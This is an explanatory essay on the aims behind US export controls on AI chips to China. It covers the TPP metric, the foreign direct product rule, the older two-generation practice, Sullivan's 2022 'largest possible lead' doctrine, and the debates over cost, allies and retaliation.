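# The aims behind US export controls on AI chips, and how they changed

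## What the chip controls restrict and what a doctrine adds

Since October 2022 companies have needed a license from the US government to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these export controls, and reviews license applications with other agencies. BIS has revised the rules several times, and their stated purpose has changed. Before 2022 the US usually aimed to keep a rival a fixed distance behind. Officials have since spoken of keeping as large a lead as possible over China, of denying advanced computing to its military, of a "small yard" behind a "high fence", of "de-risking" rather than containment, of winning in AI, and of keeping other countries on American technology.

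### What the chips do

An AI chip is a processor for training or running AI models in data centers. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first made to draw images in games. They suit AI because most of the work in an AI model is multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). Most of the small multiplications involved can be done at the same time. An ordinary processor has relatively few cores, each able to do many kinds of task, while a GPU has thousands of simpler ones working in parallel. In 2017 Nvidia added matrix circuits called Tensor Cores. Each first-generation Tensor Core did 64 multiply-and-add steps per tick of the chip's clock.

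Training, the stage in which a model learns from data, requires far more arithmetic than one chip can supply. Nvidia's H200 does at most about 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, a common setting for training. At that rate, one H200 would take about 3,200 years to complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a round number for a very large model. To finish in 90 days, a developer would need about 13,000 H200s running at their theoretical peak speed, which chips do not sustain in practice.

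AI's demand for computing also grows faster than chips improve. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite estimates that this demand doubles every 6 to 10 months, and find that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best data-center chips doubled only every 1.43 years. Over three years, demand would grow at least twelvefold and chip speed about fourfold. Developers have to cover the difference with more chips or longer runs. This is why people in the field talk about compute, the processing power available for training and running AI models, and why a limit on chip sales can work as a limit on AI. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security put the most advanced models and large clusters of chips under a single rule. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, described these clusters as necessary to train those models.

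### Why American law reaches chips made in Taiwan

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them, using production processes tailored to Nvidia's designs. According to *The United States Announces Export Controls* (2023), a note in the American Journal of International Law, the United States made only 12 percent of the world's chips when the controls began, and none of the most advanced ones. A law that applied only within the United States would therefore have restricted very little.

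The United States can control chips made abroad because only a handful of firms supply the design software, designs, manufacturing machines and factories for the most advanced chips, and every high-end chip has some connection to the United States. It does this through the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to a foreign-made chip if the chip is the direct product of certain American software or technology, or if it comes from a plant whose main equipment is such a product. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created two new versions of this rule, one for advanced computing and one for supercomputers. A factory in Taiwan that ships a covered chip to China without a license breaks US law even if the chip has never been in the United States.

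The 2022 rule covered chipmaking equipment as well as chips. It also required Americans to get a license before supporting advanced chip production in China, even when they could not tell what the chips were for.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later gave chip factories duties of their own. Under the list of controlled goods in its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a chipmaker must presume that a logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometer process or finer is a controlled data-center chip. The chipmaker can't rebut this presumption with the customer's word alone, but it can do so with a data sheet from a designer that BIS has approved, or in some cases by attesting that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

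### Licenses and the performance limit

Under a license requirement, a seller can still export if officials approve its application. Their decision depends largely on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless there is a special reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, they judge each application on its merits. The October 2022 rule set a presumption of denial for most applications. It made an exception for chipmaking goods going to factories in China whose owners are headquartered in the United States or certain partner countries. For those applications, officials would weigh the level of technology, the customers and the compliance plans.

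A presumption of denial deters some sellers from applying for a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and similar chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review for China. The agency expected about 100 more applications a year because, it said, companies are more likely to apply when denial is not presumed. A count of refusals therefore understates the effect of a presumption of denial, since it leaves out sellers who never applied.

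To decide which chips need a license, BIS uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length of the numbers multiplied)

The formula includes the 2 because the industry counts one multiply-and-add step as two operations. A chip can usually do about twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the bit length puts both on one scale. In BIS's example, a TPP of 4,800 corresponds to 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits.

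The H200, for example, has a TPP of about 15,800. NVIDIA lists the chip at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but that figure assumes sparse matrices, in which at least two of every four numbers are zero and the chip can skip them. BIS counts performance on dense matrices, which halves the figure to about 989 trillion. Multiplying that by the bit length, 16, gives the TPP. The 8-bit figures lead to the same result.

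A data-center chip falls into the strictest category at a TPP of 4,800. The H200 has more than three times that, but is below the 21,000 ceiling BIS set for case-by-case review in January 2026. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also falls into the strictest category if its "performance density", the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, is 5.92 or more. Without this test, a company could stay below 4,800 by selling the same technology as smaller chips.

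TPP measures only arithmetic performance. Chips also have to fetch data from memory, and Del Sozzo and colleagues find that memory bandwidth doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years, far more slowly than computing speed. A chip with a high TPP can therefore spend much of its time waiting for data. BIS has since added limits on memory.

### The main turns since 2022

- October 2022: BIS required licenses for advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment going to China.
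- October 2023: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the chip limits and extended the license requirement to many more countries.
- December 2024: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment.
- January 2025: BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips and for some model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training.
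- May 2025: BIS, now under the Trump administration, announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule.
- January 2026: BIS opened case-by-case review for sales of the H200 and similar chips to China.
- November 2026: BIS required licenses for chips in data centers anywhere that provide large amounts of compute to Chinese companies.

The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sees a clear long-term trend toward wider controls, "albeit in fits and starts". That is fair for the rules as a whole, but it fits the H200 less well, since BIS made that chip easier to sell to China. Growth in the rules also doesn't prove that their purpose has stayed the same.

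### Why the aim matters

A rule sets what a company may sell, to whom, and with whose permission. A doctrine is a stated aim and the reasoning for how the controls serve it. Officials can change the doctrine without changing the rule, and they will then interpret the same facts differently.

The limit of 4,800 is fixed while the best chips keep getting faster, so it becomes stricter every year unless officials raise it. At the pace Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, a leading chip's performance grows elevenfold in five years. They put the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips at 23.6 times and calculate that the recent loosening could shrink it to 3.54 times. Whether a gap of 23.6 times was too large or too small depends on the aim of the controls. An official who wants China as far behind as possible will welcome that gap and regret the loosening. One who wants Chinese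 developers to keep buying American chips will object that it drives customers to a local supplier. For someone mainly worried about weapons laboratories, the average gap matters less than whether those laboratories can get enough chips.

Fixing the TPP threshold was also a choice, since the drafters evidently knew how to write a limit that changes with the technology. In the same entry of the Bureau of Industry and Security's list, the transistor count that lets a factory clear a chip without high-bandwidth memory rises on a schedule, to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The TPP threshold has no such schedule, so someone has to decide when, if ever, to raise it.

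Exceptions also depend on the aim. The 2022 exception for foreign-owned factories in China makes sense if the aim is to hold back Chinese chipmakers, but would be odd if it were to keep advanced chipmaking out of China altogether. In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the chip controls to more countries because it worried that chips would be sent on to China. It therefore set a presumption of approval for many of those countries, but a presumption of denial for companies there with headquarters or parent companies in China.

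The aim of the controls also affects when to end them. Controls meant to keep a weapon from an army lose their purpose once that army can get equivalent chips elsewhere. But if the aim is a lead in AI, there is no obvious point at which to stop, because a competitor that has fallen behind may still catch up.

### Stated aims and inferred motives

Officials state their aims in speeches, strategy papers, press releases and the preambles of rules. A preamble is the explanatory text that an agency publishes before the legal amendments, and is the closest thing to an official reason for a particular rule. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security said it wanted to restrict China's access to advanced computing for military modernization and surveillance. By December 2024, it also wanted to "impair the capability to produce" advanced chips in places of concern. The January 2026 preamble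 presents the loosened policy as a way to secure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI.

Preambles have a weakness as evidence, however, because officials write them with the law in mind. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, on which BIS relies for its authority, treats American leadership in science and technology as a requirement of national security. Officials can therefore use the phrase "national security" to justify either a rule against missile design or a rule for market leadership, so it is little help in identifying which aim they had in mind. Officials speak more freely in speeches, which are often more revealing, but speeches have no legal force and may overstate what a rule does.

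Outsiders have to infer officials' motives, as with the remote-access rule of November 2026. The stated purpose in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) is to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by using chips in third countries over a network ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, described the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive. Shortly before the rule's release, The Information, in *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, suggested that it could help the department answer its critics. All of these accounts may be true. But the scandal need not have shaped the rule's content, and The Information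 called the rule "long-awaited". Such readings help explain why officials acted in a given month, but they are poor evidence of what the controls are for.

Licensing decisions could test the official account, since they show what officials approve when a real sale is at stake. If an agency speaks of maximum denial but approves most applications, its words deserve less weight. But the public record of these decisions is thin. In 2023 a commenter asked for figures on pending, refused and returned applications and on licenses with restrictive conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that the law requires it to withhold such information unless release is in the national interest or certain congressional committees request it. This secrecy matters most under case-by-case review, where the written policy lets officials approve or refuse and only the pattern of their decisions would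 show which aim they are following.

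## Before 2022: keeping China a fixed distance behind

Until September 2022, when National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan called for "as large of a lead as possible", US officials generally tried to keep China a certain number of chip generations behind and let it buy older technology. Under this approach, known as a relative lead or sliding scale, the level that China may buy rises as the best technology improves. The idea comes from the Cold War. John Krige and Mario Daniels date it to the 1970s, when a gap of at least one generation became the main goal of US controls (*Change and Continuity in US Export Control Policy*, Issues in Science and Technology).

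A generation is one step down in the size of a chip's smallest features. In 2001 the best US factories made chips with features of 0.13 micron (a micron is a thousandth of a millimeter), and the two previous generations were 0.18 and 0.25 micron. Under a two-generation rule, China could buy the machines for 0.25-micron chips, and once the leaders moved on to 0.09 micron, it could buy the machines for 0.18-micron chips. Chinese factories would keep improving without getting any closer to the leaders. The gap would also stay large. If all parts shrink in proportion, a 0.13-micron chip holds nearly four times as many components as a 0.25-micron chip of the same area.

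### Limits that rose with the technology

In the 1990s the US controlled computers and processors by speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In July 1999 the Department of Commerce raised the limit for general-purpose microprocessors from 1,200 to 1,900 MTOPS, and that November the limit rose to 3,500 (White House, 2000). In 1999 President Clinton also revised the limits on whole computers for the third time since 1993, according to the White House's *Export Controls on Computers* (1999). He had told his advisers to review computer technology every six months, and the White House's *Statement by the President* (2000) repeats the instruction. President Bush raised the computer limit again in January 2002, according to the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency.

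Officials based these changes on what they thought they could still control rather than on a chosen distance, though the result looks like a sliding scale. In his 1999 *Statement on Export Controls on High-Performance Computers and Semiconductors*, Clinton cited how fast the computer industry was changing. William Reinsch, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, said that microprocessors "cannot be effectively controlled at lower levels" because they were in almost every personal computer and easy to carry. The limit would therefore have risen even if nobody had cared how far behind China was. Officials did speak of a set distance when discussing chipmaking machines.

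### An unwritten rule of two generations

The best evidence for that distance is GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), an audit of the controls on chipmaking equipment and materials. In March 2001, Commerce's under secretary for export administration and a senior Defense Department official told GAO that they used these controls to keep China's chip industry at least two generations, or about three to four years, behind the commercial state of the art. They said that nobody had written this aim down.

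Under the regulations, officials were to approve most export applications for China, but to refuse or spend longer reviewing those for goods that would make a "direct and significant contribution" to certain military activities, such as antisubmarine warfare and air superiority. The regulations did not specify how far behind the US China should be kept.

When GAO circulated a draft, the Departments of Commerce, Defense and State objected that the US had no goal of keeping China two generations behind. But Commerce wrote in its detailed comments that it limited "certain exports" of chipmaking equipment to "two generations behind state-of-the-art levels", and that it had sometimes approved better machines for American-owned factories in China. Industry officials also knew of the practice, and the under secretary confirmed it again after leaving office.

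GAO concluded that the two-generation gap was a practice and not a policy, which seems right. Licensing officials used it as a rule of thumb, but no president or agency had publicly adopted it. *The Illusion of Controls* (Foreign Affairs, 2023) describes the old approach without giving a number. According to the article, the US refused exports meant for military purposes and those that would weaken its advantage in advanced commercial technologies with possible military uses.

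### The case for selling

Officials in the Clinton years thought that export sales helped national security as well as the economy. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* described a strong high-technology industry as critical to US security interests. Companies pay for research out of revenue, and the armed forces increasingly relied on commercial technology. Krige and Daniels quote Reinsch's 1999 warning that "a second-class commercial satellite industry means a second-class military satellite industry." Applied Materials, the biggest toolmaker, told GAO that it expected a fifth of its revenue over the next decade to come from China.

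A refusal could also cost an American company a sale without keeping the technology from China. In May 1998 Commerce stopped Emcore, a New Jersey firm, from selling a Chinese research institute a machine that can make chips for missiles and satellites. The institute bought a similar machine from Aixtron in Germany.

Another argument is that a country that can buy good machines has less reason to build its own. Critics of the post-2022 controls later made this argument most fully. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that those controls sped up China's efforts to do without American tools and cut the income that US toolmakers spend on research.

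Figures from the years of freer trade only partly support this argument. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2008), an update of the 2002 audit, foreign suppliers received about 97 percent of what Chinese chipmakers spent on equipment in 2006. But China's own toolmakers had more than doubled their sales in three years, from a very small base, and the government had already made self-sufficiency in chips a goal by 2002, when American officials were approving most applications. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a reply also from CSIS, adds the case of solar cells. The US never controlled the equipment for making them, yet China came to dominate the market for that equipment. Open sales may have slowed Chinese toolmakers, but the government still wanted a domestic industry.

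The security argument was that if China could buy only technology the US had already moved past, each sale would do little harm to US security. This assumed that the US would keep its lead and that a technology's generation was a good measure of its military danger, and critics doubted both assumptions.

### Did the gap hold?

GAO compared the smallest features that Chinese and US factories could produce commercially:

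| Year | China (microns) | United States (microns) |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 5 | 1 |
| 1994–95 | 3 | 0.35 |
| 1997 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 1999 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| 2001–02 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| 2008 | 0.065 | 0.045 |

By this count, China went from five generations behind to one or less in fifteen years, and was still about one behind in 2008. The president of the Semiconductor Industry Association told a congressional commission in January 2002 that the two-generation objective "is not being met, yet the controls remain". The Defense Department thought GAO had overrated China and cited a 2001 RAND Corporation study. GAO replied that RAND had used data from 1997, while its own came from the factories in 2001.

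The table compares only the best factories, however. In 2006, 82 percent of China's production capacity was for chips four to seven generations old. Later estimates also put the leading Chinese firms further back. *Moore's Law Under Attack* (2021), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, estimated that they were usually two generations behind. The industry analyst Dan Hutcheson, quoted in ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (2024), said that the gap was two generations and had been the same five and ten years earlier.

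So the US may have had roughly the lead it wanted for much of the decade before 2022, but it is harder to credit the controls for that lead. Advanced chips are difficult to make even without export controls, and Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023), in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, attribute even the Soviet Union's lag mainly to its own failings.

Licensing practice gives another reason for doubt. From fiscal year 1997 to 2000, the US approved 64.6 percent of license applications for chipmaking equipment for China. Measured by value, it denied only 0.4 percent. Many licenses limited what the buyer could make with the equipment, but US officials in China had not checked any of it in five years. The US also could not rely on other supplier countries to restrict sales. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement among 33 countries on sensitive exports, gave members no veto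 over each other's sales, and no other member saw China's purchases of chipmaking equipment as a concern.

The agencies had also let their information go out of date. To keep China a fixed distance behind, officials had to check often how advanced the leaders and China were, and what others would sell China. But the government had not completed a study of foreign suppliers of these tools since 1987, and the Defense Department had not substantively updated the relevant part of its list of militarily critical technologies since 1996.

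Slow licensing decisions could defeat the purpose of the controls. In 2001 Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), later China's leading chipmaker, ordered a machine from ETEC in California to make the patterns that factories print onto chips. The export license took so long that SMIC canceled the order and bought a Swedish machine. The Commerce Department later let ETEC sell SMIC a more advanced model.

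The practice held back Chinese factories, but it did not equally limit the chips that Chinese companies could obtain, because they could design chips and have them made elsewhere. American Affairs recounts that they turned to TSMC and other foreign manufacturers because SMIC was several generations behind.

### Generations and weapons

Even if the gap held, it might have offered less protection than it seemed to. Weapons take many years to develop, so their designers often settle on chips that are old by the time the weapon enters service. GAO gave the example of the F-22, the US Air Force's newest fighter, then in preproduction testing. Its electronics relied on an Intel processor with 0.8-micron features, at least four generations behind what China's best factories could make. In 2008 GAO pointed out that even secondhand chipmaking machines could therefore help China's military.

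Good chips don't guarantee good weapons either. Defense experts told GAO that China's arms industry had trouble making complex systems work together and turning designs into reliable weapons. If so, a smaller gap in chips was less alarming than it looked. Both points count against measuring military danger by how many generations behind China's chips were, whether that gap overstated or understated the danger. They apply less to AI, where faster chips make a direct difference.

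### Company by company, 2018 to 2020

The first Trump administration moved away from this practice without stating a new aim for chips as a whole. It acted mainly against particular Chinese companies, including the telecommunications firms ZTE and Huawei and the chipmakers Fujian Jinhua and SMIC. The Federation of American Scientists' *Winning the Next Phase of the Chip War* names the actions against the last three as the start of the "chip war". According to CSIS, the administration's reasons for acting against Huawei began with the security of 5G networks, grew to include stopping Huawei from evading US controls, and eventually covered its chip design and manufacturing in general. In 2019 the administration also pressed the Netherlands to block the sale to SMIC of an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine, the kind needed for the most advanced chips. That looks more like a limit on China's technology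 than a penalty for one company. Congress's 2018 export control law told Commerce to control "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security, but Wolf (2024), in *Testimony before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, recalls that neither Congress nor the administration defined the terms. Kevin Wolf, who had run export policy at Commerce under President Obama, was still asking for a coherent statement of objectives in September 2021.

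### The 2021 proposal to make the lead official

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had set up to advise on AI and defense, tried to supply one in its final report of March 2021. It found that the government had no framework of principles for protecting technology with both civilian and military uses, and that the Commerce Department had not yet identified any technology under the 2018 law. On chips, NSCAI wanted the US to "stay at least two generations ahead of potential adversaries". NSCAI's more detailed *Blueprint for Action* (2021) named China and called the two-generation lead a "proposed U.S. policy goal". A Reuters story carried by The Financial Express, *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors*, described this as making a long-standing practice official.

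Licensing officials had used the number as a ceiling on China's factories, whereas the commission used it as a target for the US lead in both chip design and manufacturing. The US could also reach that target by advancing faster, so the commission proposed a tax credit and research funding alongside the controls. In a draft order for the president, it wrote that such controls should slow competitors and "not stop them in their tracks".

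The commission's plan for chipmaking tools was stricter than a two-generation lead required. It called for the US, the Netherlands and Japan to adopt a presumption of denial for EUV machines and for the older immersion machines that can make chips at 16 nanometers and below. The leading factories were then making 5-nanometer chips, three generations ahead of 16 nanometers on the usual count (16, 10, 7, 5). The commission also expected the controls to degrade some of China's existing production by making repairs harder, so the plan would do more than hold China a fixed distance behind.

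It proposed much less for finished chips. It warned that sweeping controls on general-use chips would badly damage the US industry. For high-end AI chips, it recommended that sellers report their sales to China and certify that buyers would not use the chips for abuses such as mass surveillance.

Robert Work, the commission's co-chair and a former deputy secretary of defense, thought the US had a two-generation lead at the time, but a fragile one, because so much of the manufacturing was in Taiwan. In remarks that WestExec reproduced, he said that if China absorbed Taiwan, the US might go from two generations ahead to two behind.

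## September 2022: "as large of a lead as possible"

On September 16, 2022, National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan said that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had proposed a two-generation lead eighteen months earlier. Sullivan was speaking at a summit of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that carries on the commission's work.

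Export controls took up only a small part of the speech. In the text the White House released, Sullivan set out a technology strategy with four parts: investing in American science and industry, attracting skilled people, protecting technology, and working with allies. He expected about 80 percent of US success to depend on 20 percent of technologies, and he picked out three families: computing (including chips, quantum information systems and AI), biotechnology and biomanufacturing, and clean energy. He called them "force multipliers" because progress in them speeds up progress elsewhere, and described leadership in each as a national security imperative.

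The new standard for export controls was narrower. Sullivan rejected the "sliding scale" and called for "as large of a lead as possible" in certain foundational technologies, "such as advanced logic and memory chips". (Logic chips do the calculating and memory chips hold the data.) He did not extend the standard to biotechnology or clean energy, though later writers often have. *“As Large of a Lead as Possible”?* (Klumpp and Hensing, 2024), for example, takes it to cover all three families. The narrower reading fits the text better, but Sullivan's "such as" left the list open.

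He also said little about why the old approach had failed. At first he explained only that "That is not the strategic environment we are in today." Near the end, he added that the US faced a competitor determined to overtake it and willing to spend almost without limit. He mentioned China by name twice, but not in the passage on export controls.

The government had begun to act on the new standard before Sullivan announced it, so his speech partly explained a decision that officials had already made. In late August, according to Rhodium Group's *Running Target*, Nvidia disclosed that it now needed a license to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China. Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce official, had been asking for a statement of objectives a year earlier and thought he now had one. *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf* (Schneider and Zhang, 2022) quotes him calling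 the speech "a transformational document".

### A moving limit and a fixed one

Some simple algebra shows how the two policies differ. Let F(t) be the performance of the best AI chip available in year t, and P(t) the performance of the best one that China may buy. A relative lead of n years means:

P(t) = F(t − n)

If the best chips double in performance every d years, the ratio between the two is:

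F(t) / P(t) = 2<sup>n/d</sup>

Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the performance of Nvidia's best chips doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, a two-year lag keeps the best American chip about 2.6 times as fast as the best permitted one, regardless of the year.

Under a fixed limit, P stays constant while F grows, so the ratio doubles every d years, or rises by about 62 percent a year at the same pace. The table uses total processing performance (TPP) to compare a two-year lag with the limit of 4,800 that BIS chose in October 2022.

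| Year | Best Nvidia chip (TPP) | Nvidia's best two years earlier (TPP) | Ratio with a two-year lag | Ratio with a limit of 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | H100 (about 15,800) | A100 (about 5,000) | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 2024 | B200 (about 36,000) | H100 (about 15,800) | 2.3 | 7.5 |

In 2022 a fixed limit and a sliding scale would have produced almost the same gap, because 4,800 is just below the performance of the A100, Nvidia's best chip of 2020. By 2024 the gap under the fixed limit was more than three times as large. A fixed limit works like a sliding scale whose lag grows by a year every year. In October 2022, no one could have told from the limit alone which policy BIS was following.

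A fixed limit also doesn't quite maximize the lead. An official who wanted the largest possible ratio would keep lowering the limit, P, and the Biden administration did so to some extent. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) describes the administration's practice as a fixed performance threshold that it progressively lowered. Phillips-Robins advised the commerce secretary on chips during part of that time.

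The first version of the rule also had a large gap, because it covered only chips that both reached the performance limit and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but essentially the same processors as the A100 and H100. By TPP alone, the best chip China could buy in mid-2023 was about as good as the best in the world. BIS ended sales of the A800 and H800 to China with its October 2023 revision, and the limit of 4,800 didn't have the effect shown in the table until then.

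All these ratios compare single chips, but a country's total compute also depends on how many chips it has. A buyer can make up for slower chips with more of them. At theoretical peak speed, a 90-day training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes about 13,000 H100s, 5,700 B200s, or 43,000 chips that just meet the limit of 4,800. The last option costs more in electricity and networking, but a rich company or government could pay for it. Phillips-Robins and Tan put the American advantage in total compute at roughly 10 to 1 in April 2026.

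P(t) also leaves out the chips China makes itself. According to Phillips-Robins and Tan, the H200 has about 32 percent more processing power than Huawei's 910C, which would give the Huawei chip a TPP of around 12,000. Chinese developers who can get a 910C therefore have a chip with about a third of the B200's processing power, whatever the export limit. But Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, so the fixed limit still affects how many chips Chinese developers can get.

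### Why aim for the largest lead

Sullivan's main reason was that some technologies are "foundational", but he did not explain this much further. One possible explanation is that progress in computing builds on itself. He noted that better hardware and algorithms were leading to discoveries in nearly every scientific field. If those discoveries include better chips and better AI, then a country that is ahead will pull further ahead, and even older chips help a rival to keep up. In 2022 Sullivan did not make the stronger argument, which Triolo attributes to US officials, that the first country to build artificial superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage (Triolo, in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*).

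This argument is a stronger reason to be ahead than to seek the largest possible lead. If progress compounds, a two-year lead might already be decisive, and extending it to four could add little. Someone who wants the largest possible lead also has to show that a moderate one is unsafe.

A better argument is that officials can't foresee the military uses of a general-purpose chip. Older controls applied to goods with an identifiable link to weapons. Wolf's examples were a chip hardened against radiation and a component that works at a military radar frequency. The new controls applied to goods several steps removed from weapons. Modern weapons require advanced computing, which requires advanced chips, which require certain machines and people to service them. Wolf acknowledged that the overwhelming majority of uses for these goods were commercial.

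General-purpose technology also spreads easily. As Schneider pointed out to Wolf, a computer that runs weather models can also run ballistic tests, and a seller may not know where its chips end up. China's policy of military-civil fusion, under which civilian firms and the armed forces share technology, adds to the worry. Rasser and Wolf (2022) concluded in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* that China's ability to make advanced chips was a security risk, however the chips were used. Triolo replies that military-civil fusion is a vague policy and that every country's armed forces draw on civilian technology. That is a fair objection to treating China as unusual, but the chips are still hard to track.

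There is also a practical argument against a relative lead, which is that it depends on up-to-date knowledge of the rival. US agencies lacked this even in 2002, and Rasser and Wolf thought forecasting China's progress was getting harder because China was hiding it and joint research was declining. A fixed limit requires much less of this knowledge, at least until someone has to decide whether the limit still makes sense.

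Klumpp and Hensing doubt that the US could deter China from attacking Taiwan by continuing to sell it chips and threatening to stop if it attacked. They cite the Chinese government's commitment to taking the island and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. They consider it safer to withhold the technology beforehand, so that China would be weaker in any war.

### The lesson Sullivan drew from Russia

Sullivan used the example of Russia to argue that export controls could do more than prevent harm. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the US and its allies imposed what he called the most stringent technology restrictions ever on a major economy. He said they had forced Russia to use chips from dishwashers in its military equipment. He concluded that robust, durable and comprehensive controls could impose costs on adversaries and "even over time degrade their battlefield capabilities".

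Degrading a rival means making it worse at something it can already do. This is a different aim from keeping a lead, because the US could be far ahead of a rival that still improved every year. Refusing to sell new chips won't degrade a rival by itself. The US would also have to cut off things like repairs and spare parts. The October 2022 rule did restrict Americans from servicing advanced Chinese chip factories, and Rasser and Wolf expected this to be one of its most damaging provisions because it affected production lines that were already running.

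The dishwasher story is weak evidence for using the same method on China. Sullivan gave no source or numbers for it. If true, it suggests that Russia had trouble getting the right parts, but also that it could still build military equipment with parts from household appliances. Days after the speech, William Reinsch, the former Commerce under secretary, argued in CSIS's *Schrödinger’s Cat Emerges from the Bag* that the Russia measures were a response to a crisis, while China required a longer-term and more carefully built strategy. He added that it was unclear whether allies would join.

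China could also retaliate in ways that Russia could not. In autumn 2022 Rhodium Group listed several untested assumptions behind the new approach, among them that China would mostly accept the harm without retaliating. That assumption held for a while, but in April 2025 Beijing began to require export licenses for seven rare earth elements and for magnets, which American missile guidance systems need. Triolo treats this as a consequence of the chip controls. They were probably not the only cause, since Beijing acted two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, but the US could clearly no longer harm China without being harmed in return.

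### Early critics and defenders

Reinsch complained mainly that Sullivan had not mentioned the cost to American companies, whose exports help pay for research. In the formula, lowering P raises the ratio at once but may slow the growth of F. Past some point, tighter controls would shrink the lead.

The evidence so far does not show that the US reached that point. Klumpp and Hensing cite a CSIS study which found that companies affected by the 2022 controls raised their research spending by 68 percent over about two years, against 27 percent for comparable companies. According to the study, other changes in the industry might explain the difference, and the AI boom is an obvious candidate. Researchers at the New York Federal Reserve estimated that the controls cost affected American suppliers $130 billion in market value. Reinsch was right that the policy had a cost, but it seems to have fallen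 on profits more than on research.

Other critics thought the US was using its advantage too early. The Center for a New American Security's *Decoupling Wastes U.S. Leverage on China* (2023) argued that cutting off chips now would give up long-term influence over Chinese AI and speed up China's drive to make its own. Rasser and Wolf had answered a version of this argument a month earlier. The compute needed for leading AI models was doubling about every ten months. If that continued, the argument went, China would need American chips even more in the future, and a threat to withhold them would be more effective.

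Rasser and Wolf doubted that the trend would last, since its cost gave researchers a strong reason to find methods that needed less compute. They also thought that China could not simply buy its way to self-sufficiency, because it had already fallen well short of the targets it set in 2015. The first point looks only half right today. Demand for compute has kept growing fast, although Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly managed with a few thousand H800s by using them more efficiently. The critics' argument, however, assumes that China would have stayed dependent if the US had kept selling. Klumpp and Hensing doubt this, given Beijing's long-standing push for self-reliance. American leverage would probably have shrunk even if sales had continued, though perhaps more slowly.

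The disagreement about allies was more practical. Mastanduno (2025) describes the view that China's dependence on imported chip technology, combined with American and allied influence over the supply chain, is a potent weapon. *The Illusion of Controls*, the Foreign Affairs essay from January 2023, argued that chips prove countries cannot easily use such dependence as a weapon. It also objected that Sullivan's standard nearly erased the line between civilian and military uses of advanced chips. War on the Rocks (2023) warned the same month that foreign firms would have a strong commercial incentive to replace whatever American companies could no longer sell.

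Rasser and Wolf supported the controls but shared this worry. They estimated that Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASM International in the Netherlands could produce substitutes for the restricted American machines within months. The Japanese and Dutch governments introduced their own controls in 2023. Kilcrease (2025), in *Choking on Export Controls?*, counts this as a political success, but adds that neither country matched all the American rules. For example, neither barred its citizens from working in advanced Chinese chip factories. The size of the lead the United States could achieve therefore depended partly on Japanese and Dutch decisions.

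### What limits "as possible"?

Two weeks after the speech, Tarun Chhabra, the senior director for technology on the National Security Council, explained how the administration chose what to control. He said the US needed to "extend absolute advantage" in the most critical technologies, according to the transcript of Brookings' *Global China* (2022). But he saw no sense in restricting something that China could copy almost overnight, or that a company in another country would sell instead. The best targets were technologies that take years of engineering experience to reproduce, above all the machines that make chips.

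These are sensible tests of whether a control will work. They help officials decide which goods to restrict, but not how far ahead the US needs to be. Officials seeking a two-generation lead could stop tightening controls once they had it, but seeking "as large of a lead as possible" has no stopping point, because under that aim a larger lead is always better.

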